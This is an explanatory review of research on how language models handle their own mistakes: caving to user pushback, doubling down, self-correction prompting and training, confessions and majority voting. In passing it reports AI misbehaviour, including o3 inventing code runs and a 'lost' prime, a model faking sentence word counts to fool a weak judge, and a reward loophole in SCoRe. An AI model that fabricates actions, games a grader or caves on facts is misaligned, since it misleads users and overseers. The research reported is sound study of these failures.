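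Finally, a model can reach the right conclusion and still not act on it. Answer thrashing is the clearest case. The puzzle attempts in which models rejected a correct solution are less clear, because some models may still have been unsure which solution was right. In another case, Mythos Preview was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved. It quickly noticed that the problem was missing information, but it kept trying and reworked a trivial special case 56 times. Anthropic reports that it finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence.

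Asking a model about a claim separately can show that it lacks the relevant knowledge, but can't distinguish a model that never checked from one that checked and kept its answer. To tell those apart, researchers also need to see what the model wrote or registered internally at the time. The "seventeen" conversation is hard to classify even with the full exchange. Husk's objections gave the voice mode several chances to recount, so a missing check doesn't fully explain the error, but the voice mode may have been unable to count the letters reliably.

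## When a person objects, do models hold on or give way?

Models do both. ChatGPT's voice mode stuck to its wrong count of the e's in "seventeen" through several objections, but in most published tests, models gave up correct answers, often as soon as someone disagreed. One experiment found both tendencies in the same model.

### Defending a false claim

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The lab had tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with no tool for running code. Human testers wrote some of the prompts, and an investigator agent, a second model set up to draw out false claims, produced others. Transluce then searched for transcripts where o3 described actions it could not have taken, and found 71 in which it claimed to have run code on a laptop.

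In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave a number it said it had tested with a program. The user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3. o3 replied that it had found a real prime but mistyped it. When the user asked for the original, o3 said it had closed the program and lost the number. This is both doubling down and snowballing, because o3 would have had no reason to invent a lost prime if it had not first claimed to have run a test.

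The 71 transcripts don't show how often this happens, since the testers were looking for this behaviour. Transluce suggested that one cause may be that o3's earlier reasoning is removed from its context between turns. When the user asked how it had found the number, o3 had no record of that reasoning to consult. That would explain why it could not give a true account, but not why it made up an answer instead of saying it didn't know.

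In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an early trial in which Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, refused to accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, it accused him of faking them. He then noticed that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned the tool on, the model looked up the date and conceded.

Gemini had some reason for doubt, because all the evidence came from the user whose claim was in dispute, who could have typed anything. But it was wrong to claim that it saw signs of forgery in genuine material. This was a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often the model behaved this way.

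MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at BCG, a large consulting firm, met the same resistance when they tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they challenged it more, even when the answer was wrong. A business recommendation rarely has one decisive test, so a model can keep producing arguments for it. The consultants' questions may also have encouraged this, because asking a model to justify its advice invites more arguments.

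### Abandoning climate facts

At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the most recent large test of whether models give way. The whole study covered up to 33 models, but this part used 15. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers objected to the models' correct answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some models came to deny that carbon dioxide is mainly responsible for climate change.

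*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users objected, so the models lost roughly a third of their right answers. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first disagreement. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, told UN News that models can reverse their answer in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back. That sounds like a much higher rate, but if four-fifths of all objections had succeeded, accuracy would have fallen by much more than 35 points.

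The early changes are the clearest cases of caving, because the user had only disagreed. A model that yields to a fabricated study has received what looks like new evidence, so it has been deceived rather than merely pressured. The small number of further changes in the later stages doesn't show that false credentials and fake studies are weak tools, because the easily moved answers had already changed by then, and the remaining ones were probably the ones the models were least likely to change.

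Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, quotes Verdadero's explanation that AI "will be pushed to align with the users' preference". The study's design can't fully establish this, because the researchers challenged only right answers, so a model would do badly whether it deferred to users or just had low confidence in its answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, by Tan, Chin and colleagues, tests models with both misleading and corrective persuasion, and reports that they can struggle to resist misleading arguments while still accepting corrections. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o's accuracy on a difficult general-knowledge test was only 27.3%.

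### Giving way on facts a model has already checked

Another test shows that models can give way even when they have just identified a claim as false. Researchers led from the Rochester Institute of Technology call it HAUNT, and one of them describes it in Stuff (2026). A model first writes true and false statements about a film or book. In a separate conversation, it judges whether each statement is true. The researchers then confront it with its own false statements to see whether it accepts them.

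RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* gives the example of asking chatbots whether *Good Will Hunting* has a scene that refers to Adolf Hitler. Most correctly answer that it doesn't, but after a nudge from the user, many agree that it does and invent details of the scene. Claude resisted best in these tests, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The researcher writes in The Laconia Daily Sun that the reasons for these differences are unknown.

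A University of Arizona study tested seven older models in long conversations that repeated false statements. Kelley's *Study*, the university's account of the work, reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, where they had presumably seen less training text. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable under increasingly argumentative prompts, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret its replies. Its ranking may therefore reflect the scoring more than the model's behavior.

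Some of the models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again within one conversation, a pattern the researchers call "reverberation". This is hard to describe as either stubbornness or deference, since the model settles on neither answer.

More encouragingly, Kelley also reports that four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. But on a true-or-false question, a model that reversed its answer whenever anyone questioned it would get the same perfect score. To credit the models with good judgement, one would also need to know how often they kept a right answer when given the same chance.

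### How far an objection should move a belief

An objection is some evidence, even without an argument, if the person making it is usually right. Bayes' rule gives the proper size of the change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model is 80% confident in one, and a person who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. If the model is right, the chance of this objection is 30%. If the model is wrong, it is 70%. The model's new confidence should be:

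P(model right | objection) = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should become less sure, dropping from 80% to 63%, but keep its answer. It would be over-reacting if it dropped to 30% and switched. If it stayed at 80%, it would be under-reacting, but researchers would have to measure its confidence to detect this, because its answer would be the same as at 63%. If the person objecting is right 90% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 31%, and it would be a mistake to keep its answer.

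The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the person is right 70% of the time whether or not the model is right. This assumption fails if both have learned from the same faulty source. Under independence, they would both be wrong on 6% of questions. Suppose the real figure is 14%. Then only the model is right on 16% of questions, and only the person is right on 6%. When they disagree, the model is right 16 times out of 22, so its confidence should fall only to 73%.

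Repetition is a more common violation. If the same person objects again without adding new information, the model should stay at 63%. A model that treated each repetition as coming from a new, independent person would fall to 42% after the second objection and 24% after the third, abandoning its answer just because the person persisted.

How much an objection should sway a model depends heavily on the model's starting confidence. A model that is 99% sure that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change should still be about 98% sure after one objection from the same person. Disagreement alone should therefore almost never make a model abandon a well-established fact, although the model might reasonably drop a guess about an obscure one.

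### Too sure of itself and too easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured both reactions against this standard. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match its actual accuracy.

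The model then received a second prompt with advice attributed to another language model. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. In half the cases, the prompt also showed the model its own first answer, and in the other half it replaced that answer with "xx". Replacing the answer removes all trace of the first choice, which is impossible with human participants because they remember what they said.

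The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations. The table shows how often it changed its answer when the adviser disagreed or offered nothing, and how far its final confidence in its first choice was from the level Bayes' rule prescribes. A positive figure means too much confidence.

| Advice | First answer | Changed its answer | Confidence compared with Bayes' rule |
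|---|---|---|---|
| Blanked out | Shown | 0% | +0.210 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.300 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39.2% | +0.086 |

When the advice was blanked out, the model had no new information, but seeing its own first answer made it far too confident. When that answer was hidden too, its confidence was almost exactly right (+0.001). Kumaran and colleagues call this difference a choice-supportive bias.

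The model made the opposite mistake when the adviser disagreed. With its first answer hidden, it changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. At that rate, the 80% belief in the earlier example would fall to about 37% instead of 63%, and the model would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, the model changed its confidence by almost the right amount, 1.1 times as much as it should have.

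Gemma's sensitivity is clearest in the confidence levels at which it switched answers. Under Bayes' rule, with two options, a model should change its answer only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time whenever its confidence was below 77% for an adviser who was right 50% of the time, 92% for one right 60% of the time, and 96% for one right 70% of the time. The first threshold is the most striking because an adviser who is right 50% of the time offers no information, and the prompt described 50% as random chance.

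The over-reaction remained when the model could see its first answer. After subtracting the extra confidence that came from seeing it, Kumaran and colleagues found that disagreement still had twice the proper effect. The extra confidence and the over-reaction had opposite effects, so the last row of the table looks the most reasonable. A test that recorded only that row would have missed both errors.

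The independence assumption is questionable here, since the prompt said that the adviser had learned from exactly the same dataset. An adviser with similar training might share the model's mistakes. If the adviser is less accurate than the model, as in the 73% example, shared mistakes would make its disagreement even weaker evidence and Gemma's reaction even more excessive. If the adviser is more accurate, they would make its disagreement stronger evidence.

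### Why the model sticks to its own answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying its visible answer. They gave it the trivial task of choosing the even number from a pair and sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed the substituted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own right answers 8.8% of the time, so it was reading the question again, though it still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers.

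In another version, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias disappeared. This agrees with Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply. It also partly fits the idea of self-delusion, in which a model takes its own choice as evidence. But another model's choice should be about equally good evidence, and Gemma seems to have given it no weight.

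GPT-4o also showed both faults. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, stuck to visible answers too, but the researchers could not tell whether it over-reacted because they had no access to its probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. These experiments used multiple-choice questions and a fictional adviser, so they show that one model can have both faults but do not measure how often each occurs in a conversation.

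### What tips a model one way or the other

In an ordinary conversation, a model can always see its earlier answers, so the choice-supportive bias should always favour keeping them. The models in the climate study gave way anyway. Seeing an earlier answer therefore makes a model less likely to change it, but doesn't rule out a change. Gemma still switched in 39.2% of cases when it could see its first choice.

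The form of the objection may explain some of the difference. In HAUNT, the user presents a false claim, and the model only has to agree. The BCG consultants were checking advice, and the user who asked o3 for its lost prime was asking about something that had never happened. Neither request gave the model an answer to adopt, so it had more reason to elaborate on what it had already said. But these studies used different models and tasks. A proper test would put the same question to the same model and change only the wording of the objection.

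Training on human preferences could also encourage models to give way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers score a model's answers according to which ones people prefer, and people may prefer to hear that they are right. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this training can make models more deferential and suggest it as a cause of Gemma's over-reaction, but they did not compare models trained with and without it. Deference alone also fits their results poorly, because Gemma over-reacted only to disagreement, and deference can't explain why Gemma was less likely to change its answer when that answer was shown to it.

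Once a model has given way, it tends to hold on to the new answer. According to a United Nations University (UNU) summary of the SycEval study, models that had yielded to a user continued to do so in 78.5% of later exchanges. The choice-supportive bias might contribute, since the false claim is now in the context as the model's own statement, but the summary doesn't report a test of this. A user who talks a model out of a right answer may have trouble getting it back.

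## Can a model be prompted or trained to correct itself?

To correct a mistake, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. In the "seventeen" conversation, the voice mode would have had to detect that its count did not match its spelling, identify the count as the error, and count again. Asking a model to check its answer helps mainly when the answer is easy to check. Training helps more, but much of the benefit comes from teaching models not to change correct answers.

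### Three ways to fail

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested these abilities separately in three older models. Each model attempted 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions and asked whether they were correct. In separate tests, Li asked the model to fix them, with and without a hint about where the error was.

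| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |

GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but repaired only about a quarter of them. Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many as it detected, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even when the model hasn't detected a mistake. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's high detection count may partly reflect a tendency to call solutions incorrect.

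The experiment tests error location only indirectly, because the hints came from the models themselves. A wrong hint points the model to a correct step, which may be why GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse with hints. Li reports in the abstract that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8. These counts are too small to show a benefit. Newer models also have trouble locating errors. Rahman and colleagues tested six, and the best found an agent's first mistake in at most about a third of failed runs.

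Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to repair. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek repaired the smallest share of its errors (5 of 30). The idea is plausible, but the models classified their own errors, and 30 cases are too few to establish that DeepSeek was worse at repairing errors than the others.

### Asking for a second look

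In 2023, several research teams reported large gains from having a model criticise and revise its own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that two of these methods checked each attempt against the answer key and stopped revising once the answer was correct. The model could therefore replace a wrong answer with a right one but never the reverse.

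Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key, allowing up to two revisions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised twice without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
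| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Guessing could explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on the common-sense questions. Each question has five options, and the model got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it had then picked at random from the options it had not yet tried, it would have found the right one within two more attempts half the time (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). That alone would have raised its score to 87.9%.

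A third method, Self-Refine, had a different problem. On a constrained writing task, its feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Without the answer key, the models had to judge for themselves whether to keep an answer, and they judged poorly. On the school problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it made a change, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. The request for a review may itself have encouraged changes, since people seldom ask for a review of something they are happy with.

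### What newer models gain

A second look can help or harm depending on how accurate the model was to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the effect as:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Here A is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones. If a model starts at 50% accuracy and fixes 40% of its wrong answers, revision lowers its accuracy only when the harm rate is above 40%. If it starts at 95% accuracy with the same recovery rate, revision lowers its accuracy when the harm rate is above 2.1%.

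Zhang compared first and revised answers from 29 open models on three tests, which gave 82 combinations of model and test. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them, including 20 of the 28 that used yes-or-no questions about a passage. Zhang also tried five different instructions on these questions, and all of them lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least. Forceful instructions to switch answers spoiled more answers than they fixed.

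Llama 3.1 8B made the largest gain on school mathematics, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. This gain is hard to interpret because 17.4% is suspiciously low for a test on which another small model, Command R7B, scored 88.0% in Silver's experiment. The second pass may have fixed unfinished or badly formatted answers as well as mistaken reasoning.

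Reasoning models had mixed results. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 6.5 points on the school problems. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. However, Zhang had limited its reasoning to 1,024 tokens, and about half of its first attempts reached that limit, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform with enough tokens to finish.

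The most encouraging results come from problems whose answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used a logic puzzle called SAT, where a model must assign "true" or "false" to variables to make a long formula true. Finding such an assignment can be hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. After a second look, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

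The benefit was much smaller on harder reasoning tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a reasoning model, fixed about 9% of its wrong answers on one set of open-ended questions, raising its accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers to 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%. Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse at Codenames, a word game with no single right answer, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

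Huang's title is therefore too sweeping for current models, which can correct themselves when they have a reliable way to check. Reasoning models also correct some mistakes before they answer. But when they are simply asked to review a finished answer, how much they gain still depends on how well they can judge it. Stav and colleagues did not compare the second look with other uses of the same computation, so even where it helped, another method might have helped more.

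### When the feedback is good

If poor judgement were the only obstacle, a model should be able to correct itself once it is told what is wrong. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pairing a solver with a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, that wrote feedback. The feedback model had the right answer and, for some tests, a full solution. It explained the solver's mistake without giving away the answer, and a filter removed the answer if the feedback included it anyway. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in its context, until it succeeded or had made ten attempts.

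The five solvers included Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The team calculated a target accuracy for each solver, which is the score it would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The solvers improved quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below the target. On problems from the AIME, a school mathematics contest, the best models ended 15 to 25% short of it.

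With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On graduate-level science questions with four options, it reached only about 86%, even though knowing that an answer is wrong should be enough on multiple-choice tests, where a solver can cross off each rejected option. Models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options.

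OpenAI's o4-mini classified the reasons Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved some problems. Sometimes the feedback was wrong or unclear, but in 62.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the test, Claude 3.7 failed to use clear and accurate feedback, which the team calls resistance. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of o4-mini's labels, but some of the percentages are based on very few problems. The AIME set, for example, has only 30 in total.

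"Resistance" also suggests more stubbornness than the experiment shows, because a solver that accepts the feedback but can't do the calculation counts as resistant too. This probably explains some failures on an unfamiliar kind of multiplication, where no model exceeded 20%. The team found no link between resistance and the solver's confidence in its first answer, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models kept failing on different questions. Making the solver discard answers it had already tried improved the results but did not close the gap.

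Feedback from users helps newer systems too. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without it. In naturally occurring cases, a large model resolved 70% of problems without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

### Practising on planted errors

An obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to show it many examples of correction. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, borrowed the idea from self-driving research, where a team had trained a car to steer back to its lane by shifting its camera view. They fine-tuned three small models on step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed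 by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The training rewarded the models for recognising and correcting the wrong steps, but not for writing them.

Compared with training on error-free solutions, this raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points. Two of the models gained about 10 points on Sudoku, and the third gained nothing.

To find out why, the team cut solutions off just after an error and had the trained models continue. Some errors were planted, while others were real errors made by a copy of the model trained on error-free solutions. In Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of real ones. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of the real errors but corrected only 40%. It sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

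The planted errors looked realistic, since the team's program could produce exactly the same wrong step for at least 95% of the real multiplication errors they examined. But the program put errors in random places, whereas a model makes them where the next step is hard for it. If the model recalculates at that point, it may well get the same wrong result.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model needs practice on its own mistakes, which reinforcement learning provides. However, they did not run reinforcement learning, and their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their result is still a reason for caution about other training that seems to work on planted errors, such as the fine-tuning that shrank the blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*, because a model may get better at correcting planted errors without getting better at finding its own.

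### Rewarding a better second answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found the same mismatch on a larger scale in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of wrong and right solutions to competition mathematics problems. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the ones it was now making. It also learned to make few changes. When the team added examples in which a right answer was left unchanged, the model stopped correcting any wrong answers.

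Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns to correct its mistakes. A model can earn the full reward by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it, which is roughly what happened in the team's experiments.

Their method, SCoRe, prevents this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers move away from those of the original model. The model therefore still makes its usual mistakes and has to learn to improve on them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

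bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. α is a constant, ideally above 1, and the table shows the total reward if α is 2.

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

The model now gets a lower reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for answering wrongly twice. The rewards in the table also create a possible loophole, since a model would get the highest reward by deliberately answering wrongly and then correcting itself. There is no sign that this happened in mathematics, where the accuracy of first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

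Before training, asking the model to correct itself lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points. After training with SCoRe, the same request raised accuracy by 4.4 points, from 60.0% to 64.4%. The 15.6-point improvement that Kumar and colleagues report is the difference between these two effects. Nearly all of it came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which it did on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although the trained model started with fewer wrong answers to correct.

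In programming, where the team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model did learn to fix more of its mistakes. It fixed 15.2% of problems on the second attempt, up from 7.9%, and the overall gain from revising rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points. In mathematics, removing either part of the method reduced the 4.4-point gain, to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

*Learning to Correct* (2026) scores each attempt separately during training, so that the second attempt trains the model specifically to recover from a failure. As the model improves, fewer problems reach a second attempt, so the method includes an adjustment that restores the weight of this part of the training. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) aims to make correction less necessary by using written feedback during training to improve the model's first answers, because such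 feedback is usually unavailable after training.

### Corrections that nobody demonstrated

Reasoning models learn to correct themselves even when the reward depends only on the final answer. In a common form of this training, the software compares each of several attempts at a problem with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts is right, it gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces any self-correction in the successful attempt, without anyone having to write an example of one.

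However, learning to correct mistakes while working toward an answer doesn't teach a model to judge a finished one. Kumar and colleagues trained a model using reinforcement learning that rewarded only a single answer. Its first answers were 61.8% accurate, higher than with SCoRe, but when they asked it to correct itself, its accuracy fell to 59.4%.

### Learning when to hold an answer

Training a model to accept corrections can also make it too easy to sway. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, warns that models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones.

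Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to judge objections instead. The model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate context, without seeing the answer key. It then returns to its first role, judges whether the objection is correct, and gives a final answer. The training rewards correct answers and correct judgments. It penalises giving up a correct answer as much as rejecting a correct objection, so the model can't safely always yield or always keep its answer.

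The researchers then confronted the models with objections from 17 challengers, including much stronger models. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer when only one side was right.

| Model | Model right, objection wrong | Model wrong, objection right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% |
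| Gemma 2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Training greatly reduced caving but made the models reject many more valid objections. To see whether they had also become better at telling good objections from bad ones, one can multiply the odds of success in the two situations:

discrimination = h ÷ (1 − h) × y ÷ (1 − y)

Here h is the chance of keeping a correct answer and y is the chance of yielding to a correct objection. A model scores 1 if it yields equally often to correct and incorrect objections. Qwen's score rose from 6.0 to 9.1 and Gemma's from 4.6 to 10.6, so both became better at telling correct objections from incorrect ones, as well as more stubborn.

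Whether training helps a user depends on how often the user is right. By the figures in the table, training Qwen helps only if more than about 46% of the user's objections in these two situations are wrong. For Gemma, the threshold is about 37%. An expert who is usually right would do better with the untrained model, which accepts objections more easily.

Abbasloo and Cheng also retrained both models with SCoRe. The training raised the models' accuracy on ordinary tests, but their discrimination scores, 6.0 for Qwen and 3.7 for Gemma, were no better than before. SCoRe has a model make a second attempt without giving it an objection, so the model gets no practice at judging objections.

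### Admitting a mistake afterwards

A model can also learn to report its mistakes without fixing them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers and is then instructed to write a "confession", a report that lists what the answer was supposed to do, whether it did so, and what the model was unsure about. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

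In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model should admit a trick like this instead of doubling down. Suppose an honest solution to a programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Training then favours the trick. But once the model has used the trick, it can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge can readily verify the admission. If an honest confession succeeds more than half the time, it gets more reward on average than another attempt to deceive.

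OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that graded both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its word counts, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure seems to include cases where the model behaved well, so the chance that it fails to confess a given violation would be higher. When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later training run, the trained model was more likely to say that it had failed and less likely to say that it was unsure. It may have become more thorough rather than more honest.

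Confessions are a weaker remedy for mistakes the model has not noticed. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had done anything wrong. Even an accurate confession does not correct the answer. OpenAI presents the method as a way to monitor models, not to prevent bad behaviour.

Two later projects vary the design. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reviewer in a small set of added weights that the software switches off while the main model answers, so training the reviewer can't make the main model better or worse. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) uses no special training and instead prompts the model for a structured self-report alongside its answer. The report largely repeated the account in the answer, perhaps because no one had trained the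 model to confess, or because it wrote both together.

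## Do several paths, outside checks and fresh starts work better?

When a model corrects itself, its mistake is still in the context. Another approach is to generate several attempts separately, so that a mistake in one can't affect the others, and then choose among them. This helps if the attempts fail in different ways and a good one can be identified. Otherwise, extra attempts mostly add computation.

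### Voting among separate attempts

The simplest method is majority voting, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced for chains of thought. The software samples several chains for the same question, ignores the reasoning, and submits the most common final answer. Because each chain is sampled separately, a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the others.

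Suppose a model makes three independent attempts, each right with probability p, and that its wrong answers always agree with one another. The vote is right if at least two attempts are right:

chance that the vote is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each of three independent attempts has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time (21.6% for all three being right plus 43.2% for exactly two). If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, so voting makes a model that is usually wrong even less accurate. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ. If three of eight attempts are right and the other five all give different answers, the right answer wins even though most attempts are wrong.

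Attempts that can't see one another can still share mistakes, because the same model produced them. If a model always gets the same 60% of questions right and always repeats the same wrong answers to the rest, three attempts are no better than one. For partial overlap, a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies:

effective number of votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

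N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than five independent judges. The most accurate judges shared even more errors, including judges from different companies.

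In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, although the best model alone scored 90.5%, and on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since the vote counted weak models' answers as much as the best model's. Lucky guesses must also account for some of the 98.4%.

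Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per question from two Qwen3 models, with reasoning on and off, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If three of five wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, the chance is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4), or 40%. Turning reasoning on raised the chance of a match in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on competition mathematics.

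However, reasoning also reduced the share of questions that most answers got wrong from 36.9% to 13.6%, so a shared error could decide the vote on fewer questions. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but this did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

Voting can therefore correct a mistake that a model makes in some attempts, but not a misconception that affects most of them.

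### Searching a tree of partial solutions

Majority voting runs every attempt to the end, whereas tree search drops unpromising ones along the way. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose several next steps, then judge how promising each resulting position was. Search software continued from the best positions and returned to an earlier one when a path failed. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the model rates each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".

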